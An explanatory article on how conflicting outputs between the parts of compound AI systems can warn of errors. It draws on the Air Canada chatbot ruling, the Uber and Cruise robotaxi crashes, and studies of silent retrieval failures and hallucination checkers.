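# Disagreement Between the Parts of a Compound AI System as a Warning Signal

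## What compound AI systems are, and what it means for their parts to disagree

A compound AI system performs a task using several interacting parts, at least one of which is a model trained on data. Examples include a driverless car and a chatbot that sends some questions to a search engine and others to a code interpreter. The parts disagree when their outputs conflict. In a car, for instance, the camera software may detect a pedestrian where the path prediction software has an empty lane. Such a conflict is a warning that something is wrong, even before anyone knows the right answer. But the warning may not reach anyone, because every part can report normal operation while their outputs contradict each other.

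Matei Zaharia and co-authors popularised the term "compound AI system" in a 2024 post on the Berkeley AI Research blog. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, adopt the post's definition of a system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. They add that people use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline". They represent the system as a graph in which each component is a node that takes an input, applies some operation to it and passes on an output. The route through the graph can change with the question.

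Definitions of compound AI systems differ. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, require a large language model (a model trained to produce text) at the core. Stryker, in *What are compound AI systems?*, an explainer for IBM, also includes driverless cars and supply-chain software. The broader definition is more useful for studying disagreement, because a car's components can produce conflicting outputs even if none of them is a language model.

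### The parts of a travel assistant

For example, a customer might ask the assistant on an airline's website whether the airline will refund part of a ticket bought to attend a funeral, and then ask for a whole itinerary.

The retriever fetches documents. In the usual design, as Chen and colleagues describe it, software cuts the airline's pages of fare rules into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns the question into a vector, and the retriever returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. The generator, a language model, then writes an answer from those chunks.

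*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel planner built at Google Cloud that splits the work among several parts. A search agent collects flights and hotels, and a constraint manager lists the rules the trip must satisfy, including unstated ones such as ending where it began. A planner then proposes an itinerary, and a checker tests it against the list.

Other components are used mainly while developers are training the assistant. The policy is the model being trained, which chooses actions or writes responses. In the assistant, this is the generator. A reward model is a learned model that scores the policy's outputs, and these scores are used to adjust the policy during training. In the standard method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred answer labeled, and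 train the reward model to give that answer the higher score.

A critic, in the broad sense, estimates how good a state, an action or a draft is, as ATLAS's checker does. In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, the word has a narrower meaning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for language models, the reward model scores the response and the critic predicts the expected reward. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the prevailing recipe for reasoning models replaces the critic with a baseline computed from several answers to the same prompt. Developers then don't need a second model as large as the policy, but they lose an output they could have compared with the reward model's.

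A judge is a language model that developers use to grade the output of other models, for instance to check a thousand of the assistant's answers for accuracy. An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job, whose outputs are compared or combined.

### What a component believes

A component's belief is whatever its output states or implies about the world or about an answer. Calling this a belief does not imply that the component has inner experience. Philosophers have no agreed theory of belief, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, and ascribing beliefs to machines is controversial. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute by using the term "quasi-belief", which applies whenever an observer can interpret a system as believing something, based on its behaviour. Congdon (2025), in *On and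 Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map. An observer can interpret the vacuum cleaner as believing that the apartment occupies a certain space, even if it has no mental states.

Congdon objects that such an undemanding notion of belief weakens any claim about language models. That seems fair as a point about minds. For monitoring, though, the low bar is an advantage, because the same word applies to a language model, a map and a braking controller, and a log file is enough to establish what each "believed".

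When a retriever returns the page on bereavement fares, its only commitment is that the page is relevant. But its output includes the page's text, which the generator's answer can contradict.

### Contradictions, score gaps and differences of role

Two components disagree when their outputs cannot both be right, or when their scores for the same item differ by more than a set amount. A contradiction is much stronger evidence of an error. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) work with classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories. If the categories are mutually exclusive and two classifiers put the same item into different ones, at least one classifier is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the correct answer. Likewise, if one component of the travel assistant places a hotel in Vienna and another places it in Bratislava,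 at least one of them is wrong. The outputs must concern the same thing, though, since two fare quotes taken an hour apart can differ and both be correct.

Score gaps are harder to interpret. The reward models that Lambert describes learn by minimising the quantity

−log σ(r_c − r_r),

where r_c is the score of the preferred answer, r_r the score of the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores enters. Add 5 to every score and the training objective does not change, so one reward model may give an answer 2 and another give it 7 without any conflict. It is sounder to check which of two answers each model ranks higher. Even opposite rankings prove an error only if both models are supposed to measure the same quality. A reward model for politeness and a reward model for accuracy can rank two answers in opposite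 orders and both be right.

The critic in reinforcement learning can also seem to disagree with the reward when it doesn't. Its value halfway through a response is a forecast of the average reward over the ways the response might continue. A forecast of 0.7 followed by a reward of 0.2 is therefore not a contradiction, though a long run of such misses would show that the critic is badly inaccurate.

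Some components exist to find fault. The checker in ATLAS labels an itinerary valid, invalid or unsatisfiable. An "invalid" verdict sends the itinerary back to the planner with a list of the broken rules, and an "unsatisfiable" verdict starts a new search. An alarm on every "invalid" verdict would go off even when the system was working as designed. A draft itinerary is only a proposal, and it commits the system to little until it reaches the customer. An alarm is warranted when an itinerary goes out with the checker's objection unresolved.

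The division of labour appears to help. In tests with live web search, Choi and colleagues report that 84% of ATLAS's plans passed the final evaluation, compared with 27% for a single agent. Even with a checker, about one in six of ATLAS's plans failed.

### When a disagreement is silent

An alarm goes off when measured disagreement passes a threshold. A low threshold causes many false alarms, where nothing was wrong with the item, while a high one misses real errors. Researchers often summarize a signal's quality across all thresholds with the AUROC, which is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

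A silent disagreement exists in the system's data but triggers no alarm and changes no decision. Ordinary monitoring is poorly suited to catching it because health checks cover each component's response time, error rate and uptime, none of which has to change when two healthy components contradict each other. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a retrieval failure that ran for eleven days while every health check passed.

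The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, records a silent contradiction on a real travel site. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the same website, which ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the answer and booked two flights.

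In February 2023 Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot. Three days later a representative conceded that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it may have been a plain script with no learned model in it. Either way, two incompatible statements appeared one click apart, and nothing in the system compared them.

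### How much a comparison can reveal

Suppose that the generator and the checker both answer the same yes/no question about every ticket: is it refundable? Let e1 be the share of tickets on which the generator errs, e2 the share on which the checker errs, and j the share on which both err. Then the generator alone is wrong on e1 − j of the tickets, and the checker alone on e2 − j. When both are wrong about a yes/no question they give the same answer, so they disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. The rate of disagreement is

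d = (e1 − j) + (e2 − j) = e1 + e2 − 2j.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the same relation in terms of agreement (1 − d) in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the 2017 one.

Disagreement exposes the generator's errors that the checker does not repeat, which are a fraction (e1 − j)/e1 of all the generator's errors. Suppose each component errs on 10% of tickets. If the errors are independent, both components err on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of tickets. The table compares this case with two in which the errors overlap more.

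| Both wrong (j) | Disagreement (d) | Share of each component's errors exposed | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 0% | none | 10% |

The components are equally accurate in every row. An operator who sees only the rate of disagreement would think the bottom row is the healthiest system, but comparing the components is useless there. A falling rate of disagreement may mean that the components have improved or that they have started making the same mistakes.

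Since j cannot be negative, the formula guarantees that e1 + e2 is at least d. A disagreement rate of 18% therefore means that the two error rates add up to at least 18%, and that at least one component errs on 9% of tickets or more. The formula gives no comparable upper limit, because zero disagreement is consistent with two perfect components and with two that are always wrong. A single disagreement also doesn't show which component is wrong.

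So disagreement proves there is an error somewhere, while agreement is at best evidence that there isn't one. If the errors are independent, agreement cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 1.2%. But how strong that evidence is depends on j, which nobody can work out from the two sets of outputs without knowing the right answers. Platanios and colleagues warn in their earlier paper that competing classifiers do not make independent errors in most practical applications.

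Several components can easily make the same mistake, called a shared error, for example when the generator and the checker are given the same outdated page of fare rules. Giving them different evidence should make shared errors less likely. Platanios and colleagues tested their method on NELL, a system that learned to sort noun phrases into categories. To recognise cities, one of its classifiers used spelling, such as the ending "burgh", and another used the surrounding words, such as "mayor of". If the spelling misled the first classifier, the surrounding words could still lead the second to the right answer.

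Disagreement is a slightly better warning signal when a question has more than two possible answers, because two components can then both be wrong and still differ, so only identical mistakes go undetected.

### Three questions for every case

For any disagreement between components, we can ask whether anyone could have measured it, whether anyone did, and whether anyone acted on the result. Measuring it requires two outputs about the same thing, in a form that someone can compare, early enough to matter. If the system does not produce such outputs, engineers have to redesign it. If it does but nobody compared them, a monitor may be enough. If someone saw the result and carried on regardless, the fault lies in how people made the decision, and more measurement will not help.

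In the Air Canada case, the answer to the first question is yes, because both statements were text on the airline's website. The tribunal's decision doesn't mention anyone comparing them before Moffatt complained. The airline then noted the fault in its chatbot but kept contesting the refund until the tribunal ordered it to pay 812 Canadian dollars.

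## Two robotaxi crashes: sensors, path prediction and braking that did not agree

Self-driving cars record the outputs of their components, so after a crash investigators can work out what each component had detected or predicted, and when. Detailed public records exist for two crashes in which such cars hit pedestrians, one in Arizona in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. In both, the car had data indicating the danger, but the software that controlled its movement did not use it in time.

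### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

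The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. Software combined their data and put each detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". A path predictor then forecast where the object would go, using its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the predictor treated them as static.

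The predictor discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed. The system also did not assign a goal to pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have extrapolated the woman's path from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The table condenses the NTSB's timeline. All classifications after the first detection came from lidar.

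| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
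| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was crossing the road from left to right. Each time the system changed her class, it treated her as a new object with no past, so the predictor had no motion to extrapolate. When the class held steady for a moment, the predictor assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and expected her to travel along the lane. It kept switching between these two wrong forecasts.

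1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be directly ahead, so that plan no longer worked.

### A pause to prevent false alarms

The system now detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration of gravity) or a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for such emergencies. During the delay, the system withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

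Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. This was a reasonable worry. The NTSB reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and that in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. It does not say how many of the 25 followed sudden braking.

When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

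The delay was only one of Uber's precautions against false alarms; the company also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its normal limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. To avoid the crash within those limits, the system needed to recognise the danger earlier, during the four seconds in which it kept changing its classification of her.

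### The disagreement in the log

An object cannot be both a vehicle and a bicycle, so at least one of those labels had to be wrong. The label "other" is weaker evidence, since it only means that the system did not recognise the object. Tracking and prediction also conflicted. The system tracked the woman until the crash, and her recorded positions moved steadily closer to the car's lane, but the predictor repeatedly predicted that she would stay still. A simple monitor could have counted the label changes, or compared each predicted position with the position the sensors measured half a second later.

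The NTSB describes no such monitor, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. By the definition used here, this was a silent disagreement, though that is an interpretation of the NTSB's data, not one of its findings. The investigators criticised the loss of tracking history and the lack of safety backups, but they did not describe the changes in classification as a warning that Uber should have monitored.

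A monitor that raised an alarm at the third change of class, counting the switch from radar to lidar as the first, would have done so about 3.8 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that full braking would have stopped the car short of the woman if it had begun about two seconds or more before impact, so the alarm would have left almost two seconds to start braking.

That threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, though. In its report, the NTSB does not say how often harmless objects, such as bushes or parked cars, changed class on an ordinary drive. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Because real emergencies are rare, even occasional changes of class among harmless objects could have produced far more false alarms than true ones.

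How much false alarms matter depends on the response they trigger. Emergency braking at 45 mph is a dangerous response to a false alarm. Sounding a chime for the operator, or easing off the accelerator until the classification settles, is much less dangerous. Uber could have tolerated many more false alarms if the car had first responded in one of these milder ways.

### The operator, and the brakes that Uber switched off

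The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause of the crash. She failed to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It attributed these failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

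This makes it harder to explain the crash as a failure of software components to agree. But the software's design made the operator more important. Uber relied on her to handle whatever the system could not, but did not have the system alert her when it detected an emergency.

The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could have disagreed with Uber's system about braking, but Uber's design switched them off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent them.

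Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them, braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, supports the result. In that test, a standard Volvo of the same model either stopped in time for a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

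In Volvo's simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. At the same point in the real crash, Uber's system predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane. Even without control of the brakes, Volvo's system might have exposed the error by contradicting that prediction.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 after extensive changes. The predictor now kept an object's history when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority. In Uber's simulation, the new software correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before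 the original impact and stopped the car in time.

Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but this is limited evidence because it was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from 45. Most of these changes reduced the harm caused by unstable labels. Leaving Volvo's system on instead gave the car a second component that could disagree with Uber's software.

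### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing a junction in San Francisco with nobody aboard. In the next lane, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

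Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the technical cause, and released a redacted version of Exponent's findings along with a law firm's report. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

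After a collision, a subsystem of Cruise's software chose the car's next action based partly on where the impact had occurred. It classified this impact as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic. If it had classified the impact as frontal, the car would have stayed where it was.

The subsystem used tracking data from just before the collision to locate the impact. But the pedestrian was so close and so low that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar, and the tracking data put her in the wrong place. A map error also kept the software from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane, as Cruise acknowledged in its summary of Exponent's findings. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

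### Evidence that contradicted the side impact

Several components had already produced evidence of a person in front of the robotaxi. The earliest sign came 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, when the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. But Koopman reports from Exponent's findings that the software did not consider that the Nissan might hit her. A camera then recorded the Nissan hitting her. Soon afterwards the software lost continuous track of her, though it still classified her correctly at times until 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her.

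The clearest contradiction was between the software that made the car brake and the subsystem that recorded the collision. At 0.41 seconds before impact, a collision checker predicted that the car was about to hit something in the space ahead. The software could not identify the object but treated it as a possible person, and it started braking and steering 0.25 seconds before impact. Moments later, the collision subsystem recorded a hit on the side. Both outputs could be correct, since a swerving car can hit an object with its side, but they are hard to reconcile. The car took 1.8 seconds to stop after the impact, which was plenty of time for a computer to compare the two outputs.

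As the car pulled over, a camera on its left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. At 3.8 seconds after impact, the left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. At 5.8 seconds, the wheel slip, a mismatch between the wheels' rotation and the car's motion, put the car into a degraded mode that gradually stopped it.

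The wheel check worked as a disagreement alarm should, detecting that two measurements conflicted and changing what the car did. Koopman notes that without it, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. But the software treated the slip as a problem with the car's ability to move and did not recognise that someone was underneath.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure that could have contributed to the crash, just as Uber's system had reported none. The software may still have performed poorly. Koopman distinguishes such failures from functional insufficiencies, in which a component runs as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation.

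So the conflict was measurable before the car moved. It is less certain that Cruise's software measured it, because the redactions cover much of the collision subsystem. If the software did measure the conflict, that did not stop the car from moving.

### Waiting would have been cheap

A low threshold for acting on a warning was much easier to justify in San Francisco than in Tempe. The San Francisco car had already stopped, so a false alarm would have left it blocking a lane for a while, whereas in Tempe responding to one could have meant violent braking at 45 mph. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that a car should not move after an injury without human input or a very fast response from a remote operator. The Cruise car requested remote guidance but did not wait for an answer. It was already pulling over when staff connected to it,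 within five seconds.

City officials and the public had repeatedly criticised Cruise when its cars blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests this may have encouraged its engineers to design the cars to clear the road quickly. The redacted report does not establish whether this was the reason.

The initial impact involved a more difficult trade-off between reacting quickly and avoiding "phantom braking" for obstacles that do not exist. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It started about half a second later. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. A faster reaction would probably have reduced her injuries, but Koopman treats the delay as part of the wider trade-off.

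People also failed to reconcile what they knew. The remote staff, who worked for a contractor, saw the pedestrian hit the car's hood and the car pulling over, but Cruise first recorded the crash as minor. Its crisis team did not receive a message clearly describing the dragging until 3:45 the next morning. By the time Cruise briefed regulators later that day, more than 100 of its people knew about the dragging, but they did not volunteer the information. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

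### What the recall changed

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the defect was in the collision detection subsystem, and the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the update. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Because such collisions are so rare, engineers have very few real examples on which to test an alarm.

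The filing does not explain how the update works. The update may compare the subsystem's output with the evidence from the braking software, or it may just make the car stay put more often. Either change would have helped in this crash, but only a comparison would have addressed the conflict between components.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had ceased business operations by then and that none of its driving software remained on public roads.

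### Cross-checks in newer cars

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a validation layer that runs in the car, separate from the component that plans the driving, and checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer can overrule the planner as a "hard backstop". It resembles the checker in the ATLAS travel planner, except that it must check each path while the car is moving.

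Waymo calls the layer independent, but the company's other publications make it hard to tell how independent it is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single foundation model, a large model that engineers adapt to several tasks. This model underlies the software that drives the car, the simulator that tests that software and a critic that looks for poor driving in the logs. It also produces signals for validating the car's planned paths. If the model failed to perceive a pedestrian, the planner might propose a path through her and the validation layer might accept it. The likelihood depends on how much perception the planner and the layer share, which Waymo does not specify. Waymo also does not report in either post how many times the layer has overruled the planner, or how often the layer was right.

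The sensors are more convincingly independent because cameras, lidar and radar work on different physical principles. Heavy rain that obscures a camera's view can leave the radar working. But Waymo's system, like Uber's, combines their data, which may hide a disagreement between sensors unless engineers also keep and compare the separate readings.

Some of Waymo's competitors are moving towards designs with fewer separate parts. Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" neural networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at the scale on which it operates. Waymo is judging its rivals' approach, and the article does not settle which design is safer. A purely end-to-end network need not output an object's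 class or predicted path. Unless its developers also train it to do so, investigators could not draw up a table like the one for Tempe, and a monitor would have no intermediate outputs to compare.

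## Retrieval systems: when the answer contradicts the documents

When a system answers questions from documents, anyone with access to its logs can compare the retrieved passages with the question and the final answer. An end-to-end driving network may have no comparable intermediate output. At a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Paul and Nandy described a system in which 40% of the retrieved documents were irrelevant after a rebuild of the search index, and nobody noticed for eleven days. The generator wrote fluent, confident and often wrong answers from them. The F1 score, which measured answer quality, fell from 0.82 to 0.59 while every component passed its health check.

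The rebuild had changed how the system normalised its embeddings, the vectors that represent the meaning of the question and of each chunk of text. Retrievers often compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and does not depend on their lengths. Many systems normalise every vector by scaling it to length 1, because the cosine then equals the dot product, which is simpler to calculate. The dot product multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results.

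This shortcut fails if the vectors no longer have the same length. Suppose the question's vector is (1, 0) and two chunks have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their dot products with the question are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first chunk correctly ranks higher. If a rebuild stores the second vector at twice its length, as (1.2, 1.6), its dot product rises to 1.2 and the second chunk ranks higher, even though its meaning has not changed. This is a likely but unconfirmed explanation of the failure, since Paul and Nandy report only that the normalisation changed and the similarity scores shifted.

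F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in the formula 2PR/(P + R). When researchers grade answers to questions, precision is usually the share of the answer's words that appear in a reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. To calculate F1 on live questions, someone must first write correct answers to some of them.

The mismatch between questions and documents was easier to measure. A second model could have checked a daily sample of the retrieved documents for relevance. The shift in similarity scores was also in the system's own data.

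In another incident, a scheduled job re-indexed a company's documents with a newer embedding model while the system kept embedding questions with the old model. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned its usual number of documents, because it picks the nearest ones however far away they are. Nobody investigated for nine days, until a user complained.

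### 150 incidents and a set of safeguards

Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents, 97 from the public records of twelve open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. They sorted them into 23 failure modes in five groups, according to where the failure began. Retrieval accounted for 38 incidents, generation for 31, tools for 29, orchestration (coordinating the other parts) for 28, and integration (transferring data between parts) for 24. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs that passed every health check. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

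The true share of silent failures may be higher, because the sample excludes failures that nobody noticed. Paul and Nandy included an incident only if it visibly affected users or alerted an on-call engineer, and only if someone had documented its cause.

To test safeguards, the researchers built a system with six components: a question router, a retriever, a reranker that reorders the retrieved documents, a generator, a component that runs tools, and an orchestrator. They then deliberately caused each of 23 failure modes, for example by silently swapping the embedding model, and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard. Three of the safeguards compare outputs or check them against a rule.

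| Safeguard | What it checks | Measured effect | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gate | Whether retrieved documents are similar enough to the question, and whether the answer is consistent with them | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 ms per request (median) |
| Semantic validator | Whether the answer addresses the question, and whether a tool's result is plausible | Caught 81% of errors that had a valid format but a wrong meaning | 80 to 150 ms |
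| Typed interface | Whether data passed between components has the declared format | Cut integration failures by 92% | 5 to 15 ms per transfer |

Typed interfaces had the largest effect, but they would not have helped in the eleven-day failure, because an irrelevant document has the same format as a relevant one. The quality gate would have been more useful there. In the tests, it raised an alarm when the average similarity fell below 0.62, a threshold that would have caught the drop to 0.41 in the nine-day failure. But a minimum score will not catch a faulty rebuild that makes scores rise, as in the example with the doubled vector, so an alarm for any large shift, up or down, would be safer.

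The results also leave out the false alarm rate. A gate that blocked every answer would catch 100% of silent degradation, so the 73% is hard to judge without knowing how many good answers the tested gate blocked. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their figures come from a single test system and should not be read as guarantees.

Outsiders can check only part of this work. The paper promises the test system, scripts and raw logs in an accompanying resource but gives no address for it, and it names only 15 of the 23 failure modes. It also states that no single safeguard addresses more than 40% of failure modes, whereas in their workshop slides Paul and Nandy say a single safeguard can shorten recovery time by at most 40%.

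One of the incidents cannot have happened quite as described. According to the paper, moving a threshold of 0.85 from Python to TypeScript and back changed it to 0.85000000000000001, so an equality test failed and the system silently dropped 23% of its results. Both languages normally store such numbers with too little precision to distinguish these two values, so the test would have succeeded unless the software compared them as text or in some other format. The eleven-day failure is plausible, but the paper's exact percentages deserve some caution.

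### The airline page that contradicted the chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the chatbot offered refunds after travel, but the page it linked to ruled them out. A program that followed the link and checked whether the page supported the answer would have found the contradiction without knowing the airline's real policy.

Comparing the chatbot's answer with the linked page could not have shown which was right. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the correct rule on that page. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not explained why the page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

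The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. On that reasoning, linking to a source does not protect a company whose chatbot contradicts that source. The company itself has to check the chatbot's answer against the source before the customer relies on that answer.

### Checking each claim against the documents

Generators often add material that their documents do not support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test of document summaries by the company Vectara, in which the hallucination rates of four leading developers' latest models ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Developers can look for such additions by scoring an answer with a second model's token probabilities, but the more direct method is an entailment check, which tests whether a passage gives sufficient evidence that a claim is true.

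*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a typical procedure for checking answers from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which combines a retriever and a generator. The software first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. It compares each claim with overlapping chunks of the retrieved text, then checks it again against the whole text, using the first result as a guide. It labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless, then combines the labels into a verdict on the answer and points to the evidence.

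The difference between "contradicted" and "baseless" matters. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) defines two standards for an answer. An answer is unfaithful if it makes any claim that the reference text does not entail. It is factually incorrect if the reference text contradicts one of its claims, or if a specific claim in it is false. A true detail missing from the reference text therefore makes an answer unfaithful but not incorrect.

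Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness as the usual goal for retrieval systems, and an airline may well want to block any promise that its pages do not support. But only "contradicted" claims count as disagreement under the definition used here, because a baseless claim and the documents can both be right.

The main public test of entailment checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing would score 50%. In November 2026 the best published score was 79.45%, and Hobbs and Hinson reported a statistically indistinguishable 79.51% for GauntletScore, which their company sells. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims, but also 22.8% of unsupported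 ones.

GauntletScore itself relies on disagreement. Two cheap models check each claim, and a stronger one checks it too unless both cheap models confidently rate it as supported. Both did so for 20% of the claims and were right about 98.7% of those. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only if two of its models agree on it. On a sample of 2,992 claims, this rule made it accept more of the supported claims than the stronger model did alone (82.5% against 79.7%) but catch fewer of the unsupported ones (77.5% against 79.5%).

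Long documents are harder for checkers. On full-length news articles paired with summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims, the best result on the leaderboard. Checkers tend to miss a single wrong detail, such as a time or a quantity, in an otherwise correct summary.

Tests with artificial errors can make checkers look much better than they are. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on a benchmark whose errors a language model had written on request. The same approach reached only 66% to 69% on errors that models had made naturally.

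### The price of a check, and its false alarms

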